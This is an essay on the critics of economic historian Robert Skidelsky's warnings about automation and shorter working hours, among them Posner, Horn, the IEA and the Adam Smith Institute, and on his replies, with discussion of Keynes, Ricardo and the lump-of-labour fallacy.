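# Critics of Robert Skidelsky's warnings about AI and automation, and his replies

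## What Skidelsky warned about

Robert Skidelsky (1939–2026) was a British economic historian, best known for his three-volume life of John Maynard Keynes, the economist who argued in the 1930s that governments could cure mass unemployment by spending. He taught at the University of Warwick from 1978 to 2006 and sat in the House of Lords from 1991. From 2012 he also wrote about automation. He argued that it was making a few people rich while leaving many others without useful work, and that it was eroding people's freedom and capacities.

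Some critics thought Skidelsky underrated how much rising productivity helps ordinary people, or said he was repeating the mistake of the Luddites, the English textile workers who broke machines, chiefly in 1811–17, to defend their wages and trades. Others thought he wanted to run other people's lives or had misunderstood the machines, and some on the left complained that he did not go far enough. He died on 15 April 2026 at the age of 86 (University of Warwick, 2026, *Reflections on the life and work of Emeritus Professor Lord Skidelsky*).

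### Keynes's forecast and what became of it

Skidelsky took his question from Keynes's short essay *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930). Writing during a slump, Keynes tried to imagine life in the rich countries a century later. He supposed that capital would grow by about 2 per cent a year and technical efficiency by more than 1 per cent. The standard of life would then be four to eight times higher by about 2030, which requires average growth of 1.4 to 2.1 per cent a year. His forecast assumed no important wars and no important increase in population.

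His other forecast concerned work. Keynes expected a temporary period of what he called technological unemployment, in which people lose jobs because ways to save labour are found faster than new uses for it. In the long run, he thought, people would take much of the gain as free time, and a fifteen-hour week would be enough to keep them contented. By ordinary economic reasoning, if each extra pound brings a little less satisfaction than the last, a person who grows richer will at some point prefer another free hour to another hour's pay. Keynes admitted that the wish to feel superior to one's neighbours may have no limit, but he thought that other needs did. He left open whether people would use their leisure to live "wisely and agreeably and well", and he half expected a general nervous breakdown.

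Keynes was right about income. Robert Skidelsky and his son Edward found in *How Much Is Enough?* (2012) that income per head in the rich countries had quadrupled within seventy years of Keynes's essay. They called this a bit of a fluke because Keynes's errors had cancelled out. There was another world war, and population grew by about a third, but productivity also grew faster than he had assumed. Early in *Mindless* (2024), his last book on machines, Skidelsky put the rise since 1930 at about fivefold, from $5,000 to $25,000 a head in 1990 dollars. The full-time week fell only from about 50 hours to 40. By rough arithmetic, a fifteen-hour week at the hourly output these figures imply would still yield nearly twice the average income of 1930.

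The American figures have a clearer turning point, around 1970. In *Work and Consumption in an Era of Unbalanced Technological Advance*, the Harvard economist Benjamin Friedman (2015) found output per head on course for an eightfold rise by 2029. The average working week shrank from 69 hours in 1830 to 47 in 1930 and just under 39 in 1970. It then barely changed, and was 38.5 hours in 2012, the last year in Friedman's series.

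Weekly averages miss some of the gains in leisure. The Skidelskys pointed out that statutory paid holidays in Europe went from one week a year to four. British men in 1948 died on average two years after they stopped work, but by 2012 they could expect eleven years of retirement. On the other hand, the share of American women in paid work rose from 25 to 70 per cent. These changes still leave people far from Keynes's fifteen-hour week, and the Skidelskys themselves projected a thirty-five-hour week for 2030.

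In *Mindless* Skidelsky blamed three mistakes by Keynes. Keynes had confused needs, which are finite, with wants, which are not. He had treated work purely as a burden, when it also gives people a purpose. And he had assumed that everyone would share in the gains. Friedman's evidence favours the third explanation. After inflation, median family income in the United States grew by 2.8 per cent a year between 1947 and 1973 and by 0.3 per cent a year after that. Ordinary workers' wages, also adjusted for inflation, nearly doubled in the first period, but in 2013 they were 5 per cent lower than in 1973. The working week stopped shrinking at about the time most families stopped getting much richer. Insatiable wants explain the timing less well. Skidelsky told an interviewer for the London School of Economics (2013) that capitalism inflames a greed that moral codes used to restrain, but hours had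 fallen fast under capitalism for a century before 1970.

The gap mattered to Skidelsky because he saw growth as a means to the good life. According to the Levy Economics Institute's *In Memoriam* (2026), Keynes's insistence that people could solve unemployment drew him to Keynes when he was a young Oxford researcher on the politics of the Depression. Keynes wanted full employment partly because it would bring abundance sooner, and abundance was the means to that life. Skidelsky defined the good life as one worthy of desire, not merely one that many people desire. He and Edward listed seven "basic goods" that make it up: health, security, respect, personality, friendship, leisure and harmony with nature. If abundance arrives without leisure, it is hard to say what further growth is for. At the end of his life, Skidelsky was still asking how much more growth the good life requires. He raised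 the question in *Keynes for Our Times* (2026), an article for the International Monetary Fund's magazine to which his assistant agreed the final edits. Geoff Crocker (2026) noted in a review that Skidelsky, in his posthumous book of the same title, called Keynes's fifteen-hour week a "failed utopia".

### Three stories about machines

*Mindless* grew out of an attempt to update Keynes's essay. Skidelsky divided the book into three stories, about how people work, how they live and the future they can expect, and in each he paired a promise with a threat.

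Automation can bring workers either leisure or redundancy, a word Skidelsky took from the economist David Ricardo for workers whom production no longer needs. If a machine halves the labour that a factory requires, the owner can keep everyone on for half the hours or dismiss half the staff, and the outcome depends on who has the power to decide. In his own summary of *The Machine Age* (2024), the British edition of the book, Skidelsky wrote that no automatic mechanism spreads the "consumer surplus" from technology to everyone. Consumer surplus is the difference between what buyers would have paid for a good and what they do pay. Someone who would have paid £30 for a shirt and gets it for £10 is £20 better off, but a weaver without wages cannot buy the shirt and so gets none of this surplus.

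Skidelsky doubted that retraining would rescue most people. In *Racing the machine* (2017), he distinguished machines that displace workers, who then find other jobs, from machines that replace them for good. If machines replace workers, he could see no stopping point short of general redundancy. In a Vienna lecture, *Will the population become redundant?* (2018), he predicted that a minority would keep up and a large fraction would fall behind, because nothing makes human mental capacity grow as fast as that of machines. The signs he pointed to, insecure jobs and stagnant wages, may have other causes. Friedman lists competition from low-wage countries and the decline of American trade unions among the suggested reasons for widening inequality.

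The second story is about freedom. Keynes had supposed that people who no longer needed to work would be free. Skidelsky feared that dependence on machines would spread from work into the rest of life, and that governments and technology companies would gain control as it did. His model was the Panopticon, a prison designed by the philosopher Jeremy Bentham in 1786. A governor in a central tower could watch every cell while staying out of sight. Because prisoners would know that he might be watching, they would police themselves, and the prison would need few guards. Skidelsky saw the same one-way flow of information in electronic tracking and in voice and face recognition, except that people now submit to it voluntarily. In a letter to the *Guardian* (2024), he named surveillance as one of the most serious concerns about AI.

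The parallel is looser than he made it sound. Bentham's prisoners had no choice about entering and got nothing in return, whereas Skidelsky himself called it "moot" whether platforms or their users get the better of the bargain. Besides spying, he worried that reformers had come to see human nature as a machine to improve. He thought that culture grows out of the imperfections they hoped to remove. In the summary, he wrote that people who leave their choices to a system they do not control would become infants.

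The third story is about human survival. Skidelsky had in mind man-made disasters such as nuclear war, global warming and engineered pandemics. Some scientists and philosophers hope for rescue by a superintelligence, a machine that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. He thought it a form of madness to build super-machines to stop people misusing the machines they already have. But he did not expect anyone to stop the research, and in *What we should tell our grandchildren about AI* (2023), an edited lecture, he gave two reasons. First, scientists think of themselves as engineers of a better society and can always point to the lives a new technology may save. Second, NATO and China each want their armed forces to stay ahead of the other's. The remaining option was to depend less on machines. He believed that this would take a revival of religious thinking alongside science, and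 he found it inconceivable that one would come on a large enough scale in time.

### How far he was a pessimist

That last argument is pessimistic, but much of what he wrote before it is not. In the Vienna lecture he granted that nineteenth-century machinery had not caused general redundancy. Between 1800 and 1915, Europe's population, excluding the Russian empire, doubled while real incomes rose substantially, and the working week fell from a peak of 60–70 hours to about 55. He said economists were entitled to conclude that, in the long run, the material gains had more than made up for the losses. A year later, in *The AI road to serfdom?* (2019), he added that an hour's work in the rich countries produced 25 times as much as in 1831.

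He also thought that running out of jobs could be good news. In *The Rise of the Robots* (2013), he wrote that this was bound to happen sooner or later. Optimists tell pessimists that they lack the imagination to foresee new kinds of job, but Skidelsky suggested that perhaps the optimists could not imagine people taking the benefits of automation as leisure. The normal week could go from 40 hours to 30, then 20, then ten, with each counting as a full-time job, provided that the rich did not seize most of the gains. In *Death to Machines?* (2014), he wrote that the prospect of less labour ought to bring hope, but that societies like Britain's had no mechanism for turning redundancy into leisure. *Economic possibilities for ourselves* (2019) opens with a complaint that the literature on a robot apocalypse rarely looks beyond the world of work.

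Skidelsky's attitude to machines hardened over time. In 2013 he recommended preparing for leisure, and remarked that repelling the machine was all the Luddites could imagine. By 2018 he wanted governments to slow the speed and spread of automation. In December 2023, in *How to Prevent an AI Apocalypse*, he called for "neo-Luddism", his term for questioning whether a technology serves a good end and who gains from it. Even then, he applied the term "techno-pessimists" to the writers Martin Ford and Daniel Susskind, not to himself, and six weeks earlier he had closed his lecture by claiming a "qualified optimism". That optimism was heavily qualified, since he hoped for a crisis deep enough to change people's minds but not so deep that it killed them all. The label "pessimist" fits his view of politics and, by the end, of human survival, but not his view of what machines could do for people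 who shared the proceeds.

### The texts, and two kinds of answer

His main writings on the subject are:

- 2012: *How Much Is Enough?*, with Edward Skidelsky, on growth, leisure and the good life.
- 2013–2023: newspaper columns, many of them for the commentary service Project Syndicate, from *The Rise of the Robots* to *How to Prevent an AI Apocalypse*.
- 2019: *How to Achieve Shorter Working Hours*, a report he wrote with Rachel Kay at the request of John McDonnell, then Labour's shadow chancellor.
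- 2023: *The Machine Age*, which came out in the United States in October 2024 as *Mindless*.

Critics accused these texts of paternalism and the lump-of-labour fallacy. Paternalism means steering people's choices for their own good, whether by command or by taxes and incentives. Skidelsky left himself open to this charge when he told the LSE interviewer that he favoured a progressive tax on consumption, more expensive advertising and limits on many workers' hours. The lump-of-labour fallacy is the mistaken assumption that there is a fixed amount of work to share out. His 2013 proposal to spread the remaining work over more people is the kind that draws this accusation.

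Skidelsky answered critics both directly and indirectly. In a direct reply, he answers a named critic or a specific reading of his work. In an indirect answer, he meets an objection elsewhere in his writing without addressing the person who made it. *The Rise of the Robots* indirectly answers anyone who thinks that new jobs will always turn up, since it identifies the opponent only as "the optimist". The *Guardian* letter responded to the writer Ed Newton-Rex, but it is not a direct reply in this sense, because Skidelsky wrote it to add a danger that Newton-Rex had left out rather than to defend his own work. An indirect answer is good evidence of what Skidelsky believed, but weak evidence that he had considered a particular critic's case, because he may have written it years before that critic wrote.

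## Leisure, working hours and the charge of paternalism

### Posner and half the pay

Richard Posner, an American federal appeals judge, wrote a hostile review of *How Much Is Enough?* for the New York Times in August 2012. Business Standard also ran it in India, as *Working 9 to 12*. Posner agreed that people could live as they had in 1930 while working far fewer hours, but he thought they wanted to live better than that. He argued that most people get bored without things like foreign travel, films and restaurants, which people working a 20-hour week could not afford. Instead, he said, they would "brawl, steal, overeat, drink and sleep late".

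Posner also expected shorter hours to damage society. Workers would learn skills more slowly, so productivity would fall. Soldiers, police officers, firefighters and paramedics would be on duty for only 20 hours a week, and soldiers would have few weapons because munitions workers would keep the same short hours. The Skidelskys had offered a sculptor engrossed in cutting marble and a musician struggling with a score as models of leisure. Posner replied that most such people are ambitious and want recognition. He ended by asking what people who worked half as long "for half the pay" were meant to do with their time.

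The original review, *Working 9 to 12* (Posner, 2012), has a passage about England that the Indian text omits. Posner remembered the country as shabby even in the 1980s, with terrible plumbing and poor heating. At one Oxford college the dons huddled in overcoats at breakfast, in a hall with a large broken window. At Brasenose, the wealthiest college, the floor of his guest room sloped one way and the beds two others. The passage comes close to accusing the Skidelskys of nostalgia, since it reminds readers what living on less had been like. But it is weak evidence about leisure, because British full-time hours stopped falling in about 1980, so full-time workers then had much the same working week as they do now. A lack of money can also hardly have been the only reason for the shabbiness, since even the wealthiest college put guests in a room with a sloping floor.

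In *Leisure Time*, a letter to the editor, Skidelsky and Skidelsky replied that most Europeans work fewer hours than Americans, and that the French, the Germans and the Dutch do not live notably more shabbily than people in Chicago. They wrote that Posner claimed to know what Americans want but ignored the 50 million who live below the poverty line and the advertising that bombards all Americans. They said he had also missed that their book was about what is good, not what people happen to want. In their view, the best leisure engages people's faculties and requires some consumption, "but not consumption without end".

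The European comparison is evidence against the idea that shorter hours bring squalor, but it includes no country with a 20-hour week. Even the Dutch, many of whom work part-time, average just over 30 hours. The point about poverty supports Posner as much as the Skidelskys, because poor people need the pay. On advertising, the blogger Bates (2012) pointed out that advertisers were already at work in the 1950s and 1960s, when hours were falling.

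The Skidelskys' letter does not mention skills, defence or the emergency services. Seven years later, in his report on working hours, Skidelsky described two cases that bear on these points. When France introduced a 35-hour week, its hospitals could not find enough nurses to cover the lost hours, work became more intense, and the state ended up owing its staff millions of days off. Posner's worry about essential services was therefore reasonable, though the remedy is more staff, whom someone has to train and pay. In early 1974, during a miners' dispute, the British government restricted most businesses to three days of electricity a week. Output fell by 10 to 20 per cent instead of the expected 40, so output per working day must have risen by between a third and a half. But the restrictions lasted only about ten weeks, too short a time to judge how short hours affect skills over a career,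 and employers said people worked harder mainly because they feared for their jobs.

The letter also left "half the pay" unanswered. The phrase describes what happens if the week halves overnight. Neither side worked out what would happen if hours fell gradually. Suppose that output per hour grows at a rate *g* a year and that people take all the growth as free time. Their weekly income stays the same, and after *t* years a 40-hour week has shrunk to 40/(1+*g*)^*t* hours. It reaches 20 hours when output per hour has doubled, which takes about 35 years at 2 per cent growth and about 70 years at 1 per cent. If people split the gains evenly between time and money, 2 per cent growth would bring a 20-hour week after about 70 years, with incomes twice as high.

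These figures assume that everyone shares in the average gain and that shorter hours do not change hourly output. Posner could still fairly object that people who take all the growth as leisure give up the doubling of income they could have had. In his launch statement for the 2019 report, Skidelsky said that British productivity had risen by nearly 70 per cent since 1980. If workers had taken all of that gain as free time, the full-time week would now be about 25 hours, but their incomes would still be at the 1980 level, that of the England Posner remembered.

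### Who decides what a good life is

In their letter the Skidelskys relied on their "own moral intuition" about which leisure is best. Karen Horn had already questioned their right to do so. Horn was a president of the Hayek Society, named after Friedrich Hayek, the economist who warned in the 1940s that state planning leads to serfdom. In *Self-Appointed Messiahs of the Nanny State*, published in Standpoint in the summer of 2012, she argued that economists take people's preferences as given out of respect for them, and that there is no universal standard of the good life. She said the Skidelskys had searched for one in everyone from Aristotle to Catholic social thought, and had found only that people live the good life in common, so its criteria cannot be a matter of individual choice. She called this "a perfect circle". She thought it was a short step from listing goods that everybody supposedly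 needs to imposing a way of life, and that calling the policy non-coercive did not help.

Skidelsky and Horn then debated the issue directly in *Hayek, the market and the good life*. Horn had misread the book when she wrote that the Skidelskys regarded autonomy as an aberration. Skidelsky replied that their list included autonomy under the name of personality, which they defined as the ability to plan and live a life that reflects one's own tastes.

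He also argued that governments created much of the market system in which people make their choices, for instance through the enclosure of land in eighteenth-century Britain, and that people can choose only from what is available. As voters, they can also choose things that they cannot choose as shoppers. Someone may use a supermarket because it is cheap and still prefer a society with fewer supermarkets, but can choose such a society only through politics.

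Horn called the Skidelskys' policies "proven recipes for disaster". Skidelsky replied that most of them were untried. No government had introduced a progressive consumption tax, he said, and only Alaska paid its citizens an unconditional income. Governments had tried redistribution, and growth was faster in the 1950s and 1960s, when they took it furthest, than it has been since. This is a good answer to the claim that the policies were proven to fail, but it does not show that the untried ones would work, and the postwar boom had other possible causes.

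In the final reply, Horn wrote that a purchase is voluntary but a law applies even to those who disagree with it, so collective choice involves coercion unless everyone agrees. She argued that people who dislike supermarkets can shop at smaller stores, but paternalists would rather ban supermarkets, which she called a dangerous step towards totalitarianism.

Skidelsky had not proposed a ban, and by Horn's reasoning the laws of property and contract are coercive too. Her remedy also fails in the case he had in mind, because one loyal customer cannot keep a small shop open after the others have left, just as one employee cannot work 30 hours at a firm that offers only 40. But she was right that somebody pays, since a consumption tax takes money from a person who enjoys both long hours and shopping. Skidelsky gave no argument in the exchange that this person is mistaken. He said only that there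 is such a thing as the good life and that people can know it, which she had disputed.

A reviewer for the Mises Institute, an American free-market body, complained in *On the Skids* (Mises Wire) that the Skidelskys cite John Stuart Mill when he suits them but never answer his argument that people gain more by letting each other live as they please. Skidelsky does not seem to have replied to this review. The closest he comes to an answer is in the book, where he and Edward wrote that every political system favours some ways of living and that paternalists should at least be honest about it.

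### The 2019 report

By 2019 Skidelsky had a simpler defence, that most people already wanted to work less. John McDonnell, the shadow chancellor, had asked him to look into a legal limit on working hours, and his report cited a trade union survey in which eight in ten British workers said they would like to work less. Full-time employees in Britain worked 42.5 hours a week, against an EU average of 41.2. On this view, it is not paternalism to help people who want shorter hours and cannot get them.

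Fewer people want shorter hours if their pay would fall too. An editorial in The Guardian (2022) said that about 10 million people, almost a third of those in work, would work fewer hours if they could, but only 3 million of them would do so for less pay. Wanting the same money for less work shows little about how much people value leisure. Skidelsky described a German case that is better evidence, because the workers had to choose between higher pay and more holiday. In a group of railway and transport employees, 56 per cent took six extra days off. He admitted that low-paid workers could not afford to make that choice.

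Skidelsky put the end of falling hours down mainly to lost bargaining power. Productivity growth, he wrote, enables hours to fall but does not cause them to. Between 1945 and 1975 unemployment averaged less than 2 per cent, so labour was scarce and unions could win higher pay and shorter hours together. He made six proposals:

- a public job, at no less than the living wage, for anyone who cannot find work in the private sector
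- investment in the public sector, including automation, to bring in a 35-hour week there within ten years without loss of pay
- the use of government contracts to improve pay, conditions and hours at private firms
- forums where employers, unions and government discuss pay, hours and automation, with priority for low-paid industries
- a duty on listed companies to forecast how new machinery will affect jobs and hours
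- stronger individual rights over working time, including an end to the British opt-out from the EU's 48-hour limit

Cutting the working week from 42.5 hours to the target of 35 without losing output would require workers to produce 21 per cent more per hour, which takes ten years at 2 per cent annual growth. British productivity grew by 2.3 per cent a year between 1979 and 2007, but by only 0.4 per cent a year after that. At the later rate, the same change would take nearly 50 years.

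The Institute of Economic Affairs (IEA), a free-market think tank in London, attacked the plan in *The Skidelsky Report*. It argued that most British workers already choose jobs with the hours they want, because a flexible labour market offers them an unusually wide range of contracts. It also argued that heart surgeons, firefighters and home carers cannot fit all their work into less time, so customers or taxpayers would have to pay for extra staff. The IEA complained that Skidelsky had not costed the job guarantee or considered the usual problems with such schemes, which can pay for jobs that would have existed anyway and destroy others by competing with ordinary employers. It ended by calling the pamphlet a "nostalgic Blast from the Past", a charge Posner had only hinted at.

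Skidelsky does not seem to have answered the IEA directly, but his report indirectly addresses the question of choice. He wrote that people do choose their hours, but within limits set by employers, social norms and the distribution of wealth. He had also made the point about carers and hospitals himself, and had not proposed the imposed four-day week that the IEA criticised. The complaint about cost is harder to dismiss. He compared about £300 a week for a guaranteed job with £73 in unemployment benefit, and expected the spending largely to pay for itself in a downturn, but he gave no total. If all 1.29 million registered unemployed people had moved from that benefit into such jobs, the difference would have been about £15 billion a year, before adding the cost of running the scheme or subtracting the extra tax revenue.

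Some on the left thought the report too timid. Will Stronge, co-director of the think tank Autonomy, wrote in *A four-day working week is common sense* (The Guardian, 2019) that Skidelsky had not been particularly ambitious. Stronge wanted a basic income, a say for workers in how employers use technology, and a four-day week within a decade.

Other commentators took Skidelsky's rejection of a national cap like the French one to mean that he opposed shorter hours altogether. In *How to work less*, he called this "completely wrong", arguing that one limit does not suit every industry and that France had conceded so many exceptions that its law was discredited. The report confirms that he did not oppose shorter hours altogether, but he was less clear in it about legal limits. He called a nationwide cap neither realistic nor even desirable, yet a page later he wanted to "prepare the ground for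 hour-capping legislation". He may have meant limits that vary by industry.

### The Daily Mail article

A few months after the report, in *Economic possibilities for ourselves*, Skidelsky argued that the debate about robots neglected leisure because of two assumptions: that human wants are insatiable and that work is the main source of meaning in life. He wrote that neither is historically true, and that the race to consume began no earlier than the late nineteenth century. He added that free time need not be idle and that education could help people use it, which partly answers Posner's last question.

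Just over two years later he seemed to argue the opposite. He wrote in the Daily Mail on 17 February 2022 that people were deluded if they thought working from home and a four-day week were "anything other than a looming disaster for the UK". He now stressed that Keynes had failed to foresee people's insatiable demand for goods. He accused union leaders of a "dismal understanding of economics" for believing that cutting each worker's hours would create more jobs. The quotations come from the Progressive Economy Forum's *Rejoinder to Robert Skidelsky*, evidently by the economist Geoff Tily. The Forum had helped to publish and launch the 2019 report.

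Skidelsky's accusation is close to the lump-of-labour charge that economists make against people who fear automation. Tily replied that union leaders had never believed in a fixed amount of work. He said they had always argued that better-paid workers spend more, which strengthens the whole economy, and that shorter hours are another way to share the gains. He thought Skidelsky was closer to the fallacy because he assumed that the capital available to meet people's wants was limited. Sharing work can make sense in a slump, when there is less work for a time. In 2019 Skidelsky had described how German manufacturers cut hours to avoid redundancies.

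Tily gave another explanation for the recent rise in hours, that real pay had fallen and people had to work more to make up for it. His projection, from the 1945–75 trend, of a 20-hour week by 2021 was less convincing. The New Economics Foundation had used almost the same years and arrived at about 34 hours for full-time workers.

Parts of the Daily Mail article fit what Skidelsky had written before. He had always said that shorter hours depend on productivity, which had barely grown since 2008. His point about wants had also appeared in a footnote to his 2019 report, which said that most people had so far preferred more income to less work. But the same report credited unions with many of the past reductions in hours, and called the estimated 350,000 jobs created in the early years of France's 35-hour law a reasonable outcome. At its launch he said it was reasonable to assume that people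 had not become much greedier since 1980. He had also proposed work-sharing himself in 2013. So he had changed his mind about the unions' case, and he now gave much more weight to people's wants. There is little sign that he gave up the goal of shorter hours. In June 2022 his own website carried the Guardian editorial, which praised his 2019 report, and a year later, in *The Machine Age*, he still presented leisure as the promise of automation. He does not seem to have replied to Tily.

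### Working time in 2026

The five-day week is still the norm. In *Work time reduction*, the University of Leeds economist David Spencer (2026) doubts that either artificial intelligence or company trials will change that on their own. He sees few signs so far that AI is reducing the amount of work. If it did put people out of jobs, he argues, wages might fall far enough to make workers cheaper than machines, as has already happened with hand car washes. Four-day trials have succeeded at a small minority of firms, but most employers still expect a shorter week to cost them money. Many employees have reason to be wary too, since a four-day week could cut an hourly worker's pay by a fifth.

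Much like Skidelsky in 2019, Spencer argues that hours stopped falling partly because workers lost collective power, and that reducing them again will take unions and the state. He goes further in saying that success will ultimately require a future beyond capitalism. That claim is hard to reconcile with the long fall in hours under capitalism before 1970. Governments are currently opposing shorter hours. Greece and Germany have linked growth to longer working, and Britain's Labour government has resisted trials of a four-day week in the public sector, where Skidelsky had wanted the state to set the standard for everyone else.

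## Jobs, wages and the charge of Luddism

Shorter hours were also Skidelsky's first answer to the fear that machines would take people's jobs. In *Lumpy Labor*, a column for Project Syndicate in May 2011, he called work-sharing "surely the most civilized solution" to unemployment caused by technology. He made the case again in *The Rise of the Robots* in February 2013. People in poor countries often share a limited amount of work, which economists call disguised unemployment. Skidelsky agreed that this was bad for people trying to escape poverty, but thought it made sense in rich countries, where machines had already lifted most people out of poverty.

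Skidelsky worried that the unemployment left after each recovery had been rising for about 25 years, and that successful new companies employed few people. Twitter, he wrote, was worth $9 billion but had only 400 staff, about as many as a medium-sized carpet factory. He did not blame automation for the rise in unemployment after 2008.

### From sharing work to slowing machines

Some readers called Skidelsky a Luddite for this, even though he had criticised the Luddites in the same column for trying to repel the machine. Two days after the column appeared, a blogger reported the accusation in *Skidelsky on Robots and Unemployment* (2013) and called it "utterly unfair" because Skidelsky did not oppose automation as such.

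A year later, in *Death to Machines?*, Skidelsky was kinder to the Luddites, writing that they were wrong on many points but perhaps deserved "more than a footnote" in history. They had argued that cheap machines would push down wages, and the most thoughtful of them had understood that businesses suffer when their customers' real incomes fall. He also cited the historians' view that the Luddites were victims of a temporary combination of rising prices and falling wages, which they wrongly blamed on the machines.

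By 2018 Skidelsky thought the Luddites had been right about their own trade. He told his Vienna audience that handloom weavers' pay fell from 23 shillings a week in 1800 to 6 shillings in 1830, and that about 240,000 of their jobs disappeared between 1829 and 1860. He blamed the power loom for both. But he said that power looms did not outnumber handloom weavers until the early 1840s, so the weavers' pay had collapsed while they still outnumbered the machines. A minority of faster looms may have been enough to set the price of cloth for everyone. Other pressures, such as a surplus of weavers, may also have lowered pay.

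Skidelsky first called for governments to hold automation back in the same month. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, had warned that the United States would lose its global dominance if it slowed automation on its own. In *Automation and American leadership* (2018), Skidelsky called such calculations "largely bogus". He wrote that every citizen has a right not to be left too far behind, so some slowdown of globalisation and automation was inescapable.

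In his December 2023 column *How to Prevent an AI Apocalypse*, Skidelsky proposed bringing "neo-Luddism and redistribution" into public debate. He suggested that a neo-Luddite might ask why societies that already produce enough for everyone to live comfortably still try to maximise growth. One possible answer was that they do not share wealth and income fairly. In *Humans and Machines* (2025), a text based on his recent talks, he called himself a neo-Luddite. He wanted to slow the rate at which machines destroy jobs, and to pay people replacement incomes out of "swingeing wealth taxes".

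The charge of Luddism was wrong in 2013 but had some truth in it from 2018, because Skidelsky had come to favour holding machines back to protect people's livelihoods. This was close to what he had once criticised the Luddites for. He never proposed breaking machines, though, and he always cared more about who gained from them than about stopping them.

### Ricardo's chapter on machinery

Skidelsky's main authority for taking the Luddites seriously was David Ricardo, the most influential economist of the early nineteenth century. Ricardo at first saw no threat to workers from machines, and he later explained why with the example of stockings. If a machine lets the same workers make four times as many stockings, and people want only twice as many, half the workers have to leave the trade. But the capital that employed them still exists, and Ricardo assumed that its owners would use it to employ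 these workers in making something else, because people's desire for comforts has no limit. Wages would not fall, and workers would benefit from cheaper goods like everyone else.

Ricardo changed his mind in a chapter called "On Machinery", which he added to the third edition of his *Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* in 1821. Skidelsky credited much of the change to John Barton, a now little-known economist who had pointed out in 1817 that capitalists can spend their profits on new machines instead of extra workers. In *Robocalypse Now?*, a paper for the IEA, Shackleton (2018) explains that economists of Ricardo's time believed that employers paid wages out of a fund of "circulating capital", and that investment in machines moved money out of this fund.

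Suppose an employer has £1,000 a year for wages, and one year spends £400 of it on workers who build a machine. After that, the £400 is tied up in the machine and only £600 remains for wages, although the employer's profits may have risen. Ricardo concluded that machinery could make part of the population "redundant", and that workers who thought it often harmed them were not simply prejudiced or mistaken.

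Ricardo did not think machines would inevitably hurt workers. Higher profits would lead to more saving and investment, which would give some of the displaced workers new jobs. He also opposed slowing mechanisation, because capital would then go abroad, and he thought this would harm workers even more than the machines did. Skidelsky acknowledged all this in the Vienna lecture, and pointed out that the Council on Foreign Relations was now making a similar argument. Ricardo therefore supports Skidelsky's claim that machines can hurt workers, but not his proposal to slow mechanisation.

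Skidelsky was careless about when Ricardo wrote the chapter. In 2014 he dated the third edition to 1817, the year of the first, and in 2023 he again placed Ricardo's remark in an "1817 book". In Vienna he gave the correct date but said that the worst of the Luddite disorders came between the two editions, although by his own 2014 account they peaked in 1811–12. Ricardo's change of mind came about four years after the machine-breaking ended.

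### The lump-of-labour fallacy

Many economists would say that Ricardo's chapter and Skidelsky's columns underestimate how many new jobs appear when machines take over old ones. Lawson (2020) calls this the "Luddite fallacy", the lump-of-labour fallacy applied to robots, in *These are the droids you're looking for*, a paper for the Adam Smith Institute, a free-market think tank in London.

The American economist Paul Krugman used railways to explain the mistake in 1998, in a passage that the blogger Sandwichman (2015) quotes in *Paul Krugman, Accidental Austerian*. He wrote that American railways carried more freight than in 1980 with barely a third as many workers, yet employment across the economy had kept up well with a growing labour force. He argued that higher productivity can reduce jobs in one industry without reducing them overall.

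Shackleton argues that when machines make a good cheaper to produce, its price falls. If the owners keep the savings as profit instead, this attracts new firms, whose competition brings the price down. Households spend what they save on other things, and the businesses that supply those things need workers. Shackleton admits that this adjustment can take a long time if people lack the right skills or cannot move to where the jobs are. But he points out that the proportion of people in work is at least as high as it was fifty or even a hundred years ago.

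Krugman was criticising the journalist William Greider, and Shackleton and Lawson were writing about automation in general, so none of them was attacking Skidelsky. Sandwichman, who thinks the lump-of-labour accusation is at the core of what is wrong with economics, counts Skidelsky as an ally. Still, Krugman's argument undermines the Twitter example. A company with 400 staff shows very little about total employment, because its owners, staff and customers spend their money on things other people make.

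Skidelsky's broader argument does not depend on the amount of work being fixed. In 2013 he expected machines to take the better jobs that displaced workers might train for. By 2025 he was arguing that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any mental task a person can, could also take the new jobs that automation creates. If so, even an unlimited amount of work could include very little that employers would pay a person to do.

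An economist could reply that people will always find work if they accept low enough pay. That may be true, but the dispute is then about pay rather than the number of jobs. Skidelsky discussed the effect on pay in 2014. If a machine that costs $5 an hour can do the same work as a person who costs $10, employers will keep replacing people until wages fall to $5. As machines improve, wages will fall further towards zero.

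Skidelsky acknowledged that this had not happened in the industrial age. Machines had made goods cheaper, so wages bought more. Higher productivity had let employers pay more, often under pressure from trade unions. Workers could also usually do things that machines could not. He thought computers were now much closer substitutes for people, especially in services such as retail, and he blamed them for a thirty-year fall in wages' share of national income.

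### The Adam Smith Institute's answer

The Adam Smith Institute criticised Skidelsky in *The simple answer to Skidelsky's question*. It quoted him as saying that the problem was to pass on the gains from higher productivity as "higher wages and non-work income", and that the political debate was about how much public intervention this would take. By non-work income he probably meant something like a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work. In a 2016 Guardian column, which the Basic Income Earth Network summarised, he had recommended one so that the benefits of automation would go "to the many, not just to the few".

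The Institute replied that no intervention was needed. It argued that a person's real income is what they can consume as a result of their work, not the money they earn. Automation increases how much an economy can produce and competition lowers prices, so people are better off even if their wages have not risen. On this view, Skidelsky was wrong to look for the benefits in wages rather than in prices.

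To show how large these benefits are, the Institute cited the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that about 97 per cent of the gains from entrepreneurial innovation go to consumers. It admitted that such innovation is not quite the same as automation. The estimate is good evidence against the idea that inventors and their investors keep most of the value they create. But it does not show how the gains are divided among consumers, and people who buy more gain more. It also leaves out whatever displaced workers have lost.

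The Institute is right about workers who keep their jobs and their pay, but Skidelsky was worried about those whose pay falls or who lose their jobs. Suppose a new machine cuts the price of a shirt from $10 to $5. Someone who still earns $10 an hour can now buy two shirts with an hour's pay instead of one. Someone whose pay has fallen to $5 an hour can buy one, as before, and someone who has lost their job cannot buy any.

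In reality people buy more than shirts, so cheaper shirts do less to help anyone whose pay falls. If clothes take up a tenth of a household's spending, halving their price cuts the household's cost of living by only 5 per cent. Most people are slightly better off, but a shirt-maker whose pay has halved is much worse off. The handloom weavers lost nearly three-quarters of their weekly pay. Cheaper cloth alone could not have made up for that, because they also had to buy food and pay rent.

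Labour's share of income affects the result too. If the same price index is used for pay and output, average real pay per hour equals output per hour multiplied by labour's share:

real hourly pay = labour's share × output per hour

If output per hour doubles, real pay also doubles if labour's share is constant, and stays the same only if that share halves. So the fall in labour's share that Skidelsky described in 2014 does not by itself mean that workers were getting poorer, only that they were getting less of the gain than they would have with a constant share.

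However, averages can hide what happens to most workers. Friedman's figures show that ordinary American wages stagnated for a long time. This counts against the Institute's claim that markets pass on the gains without help, though machines may not have caused the stagnation.

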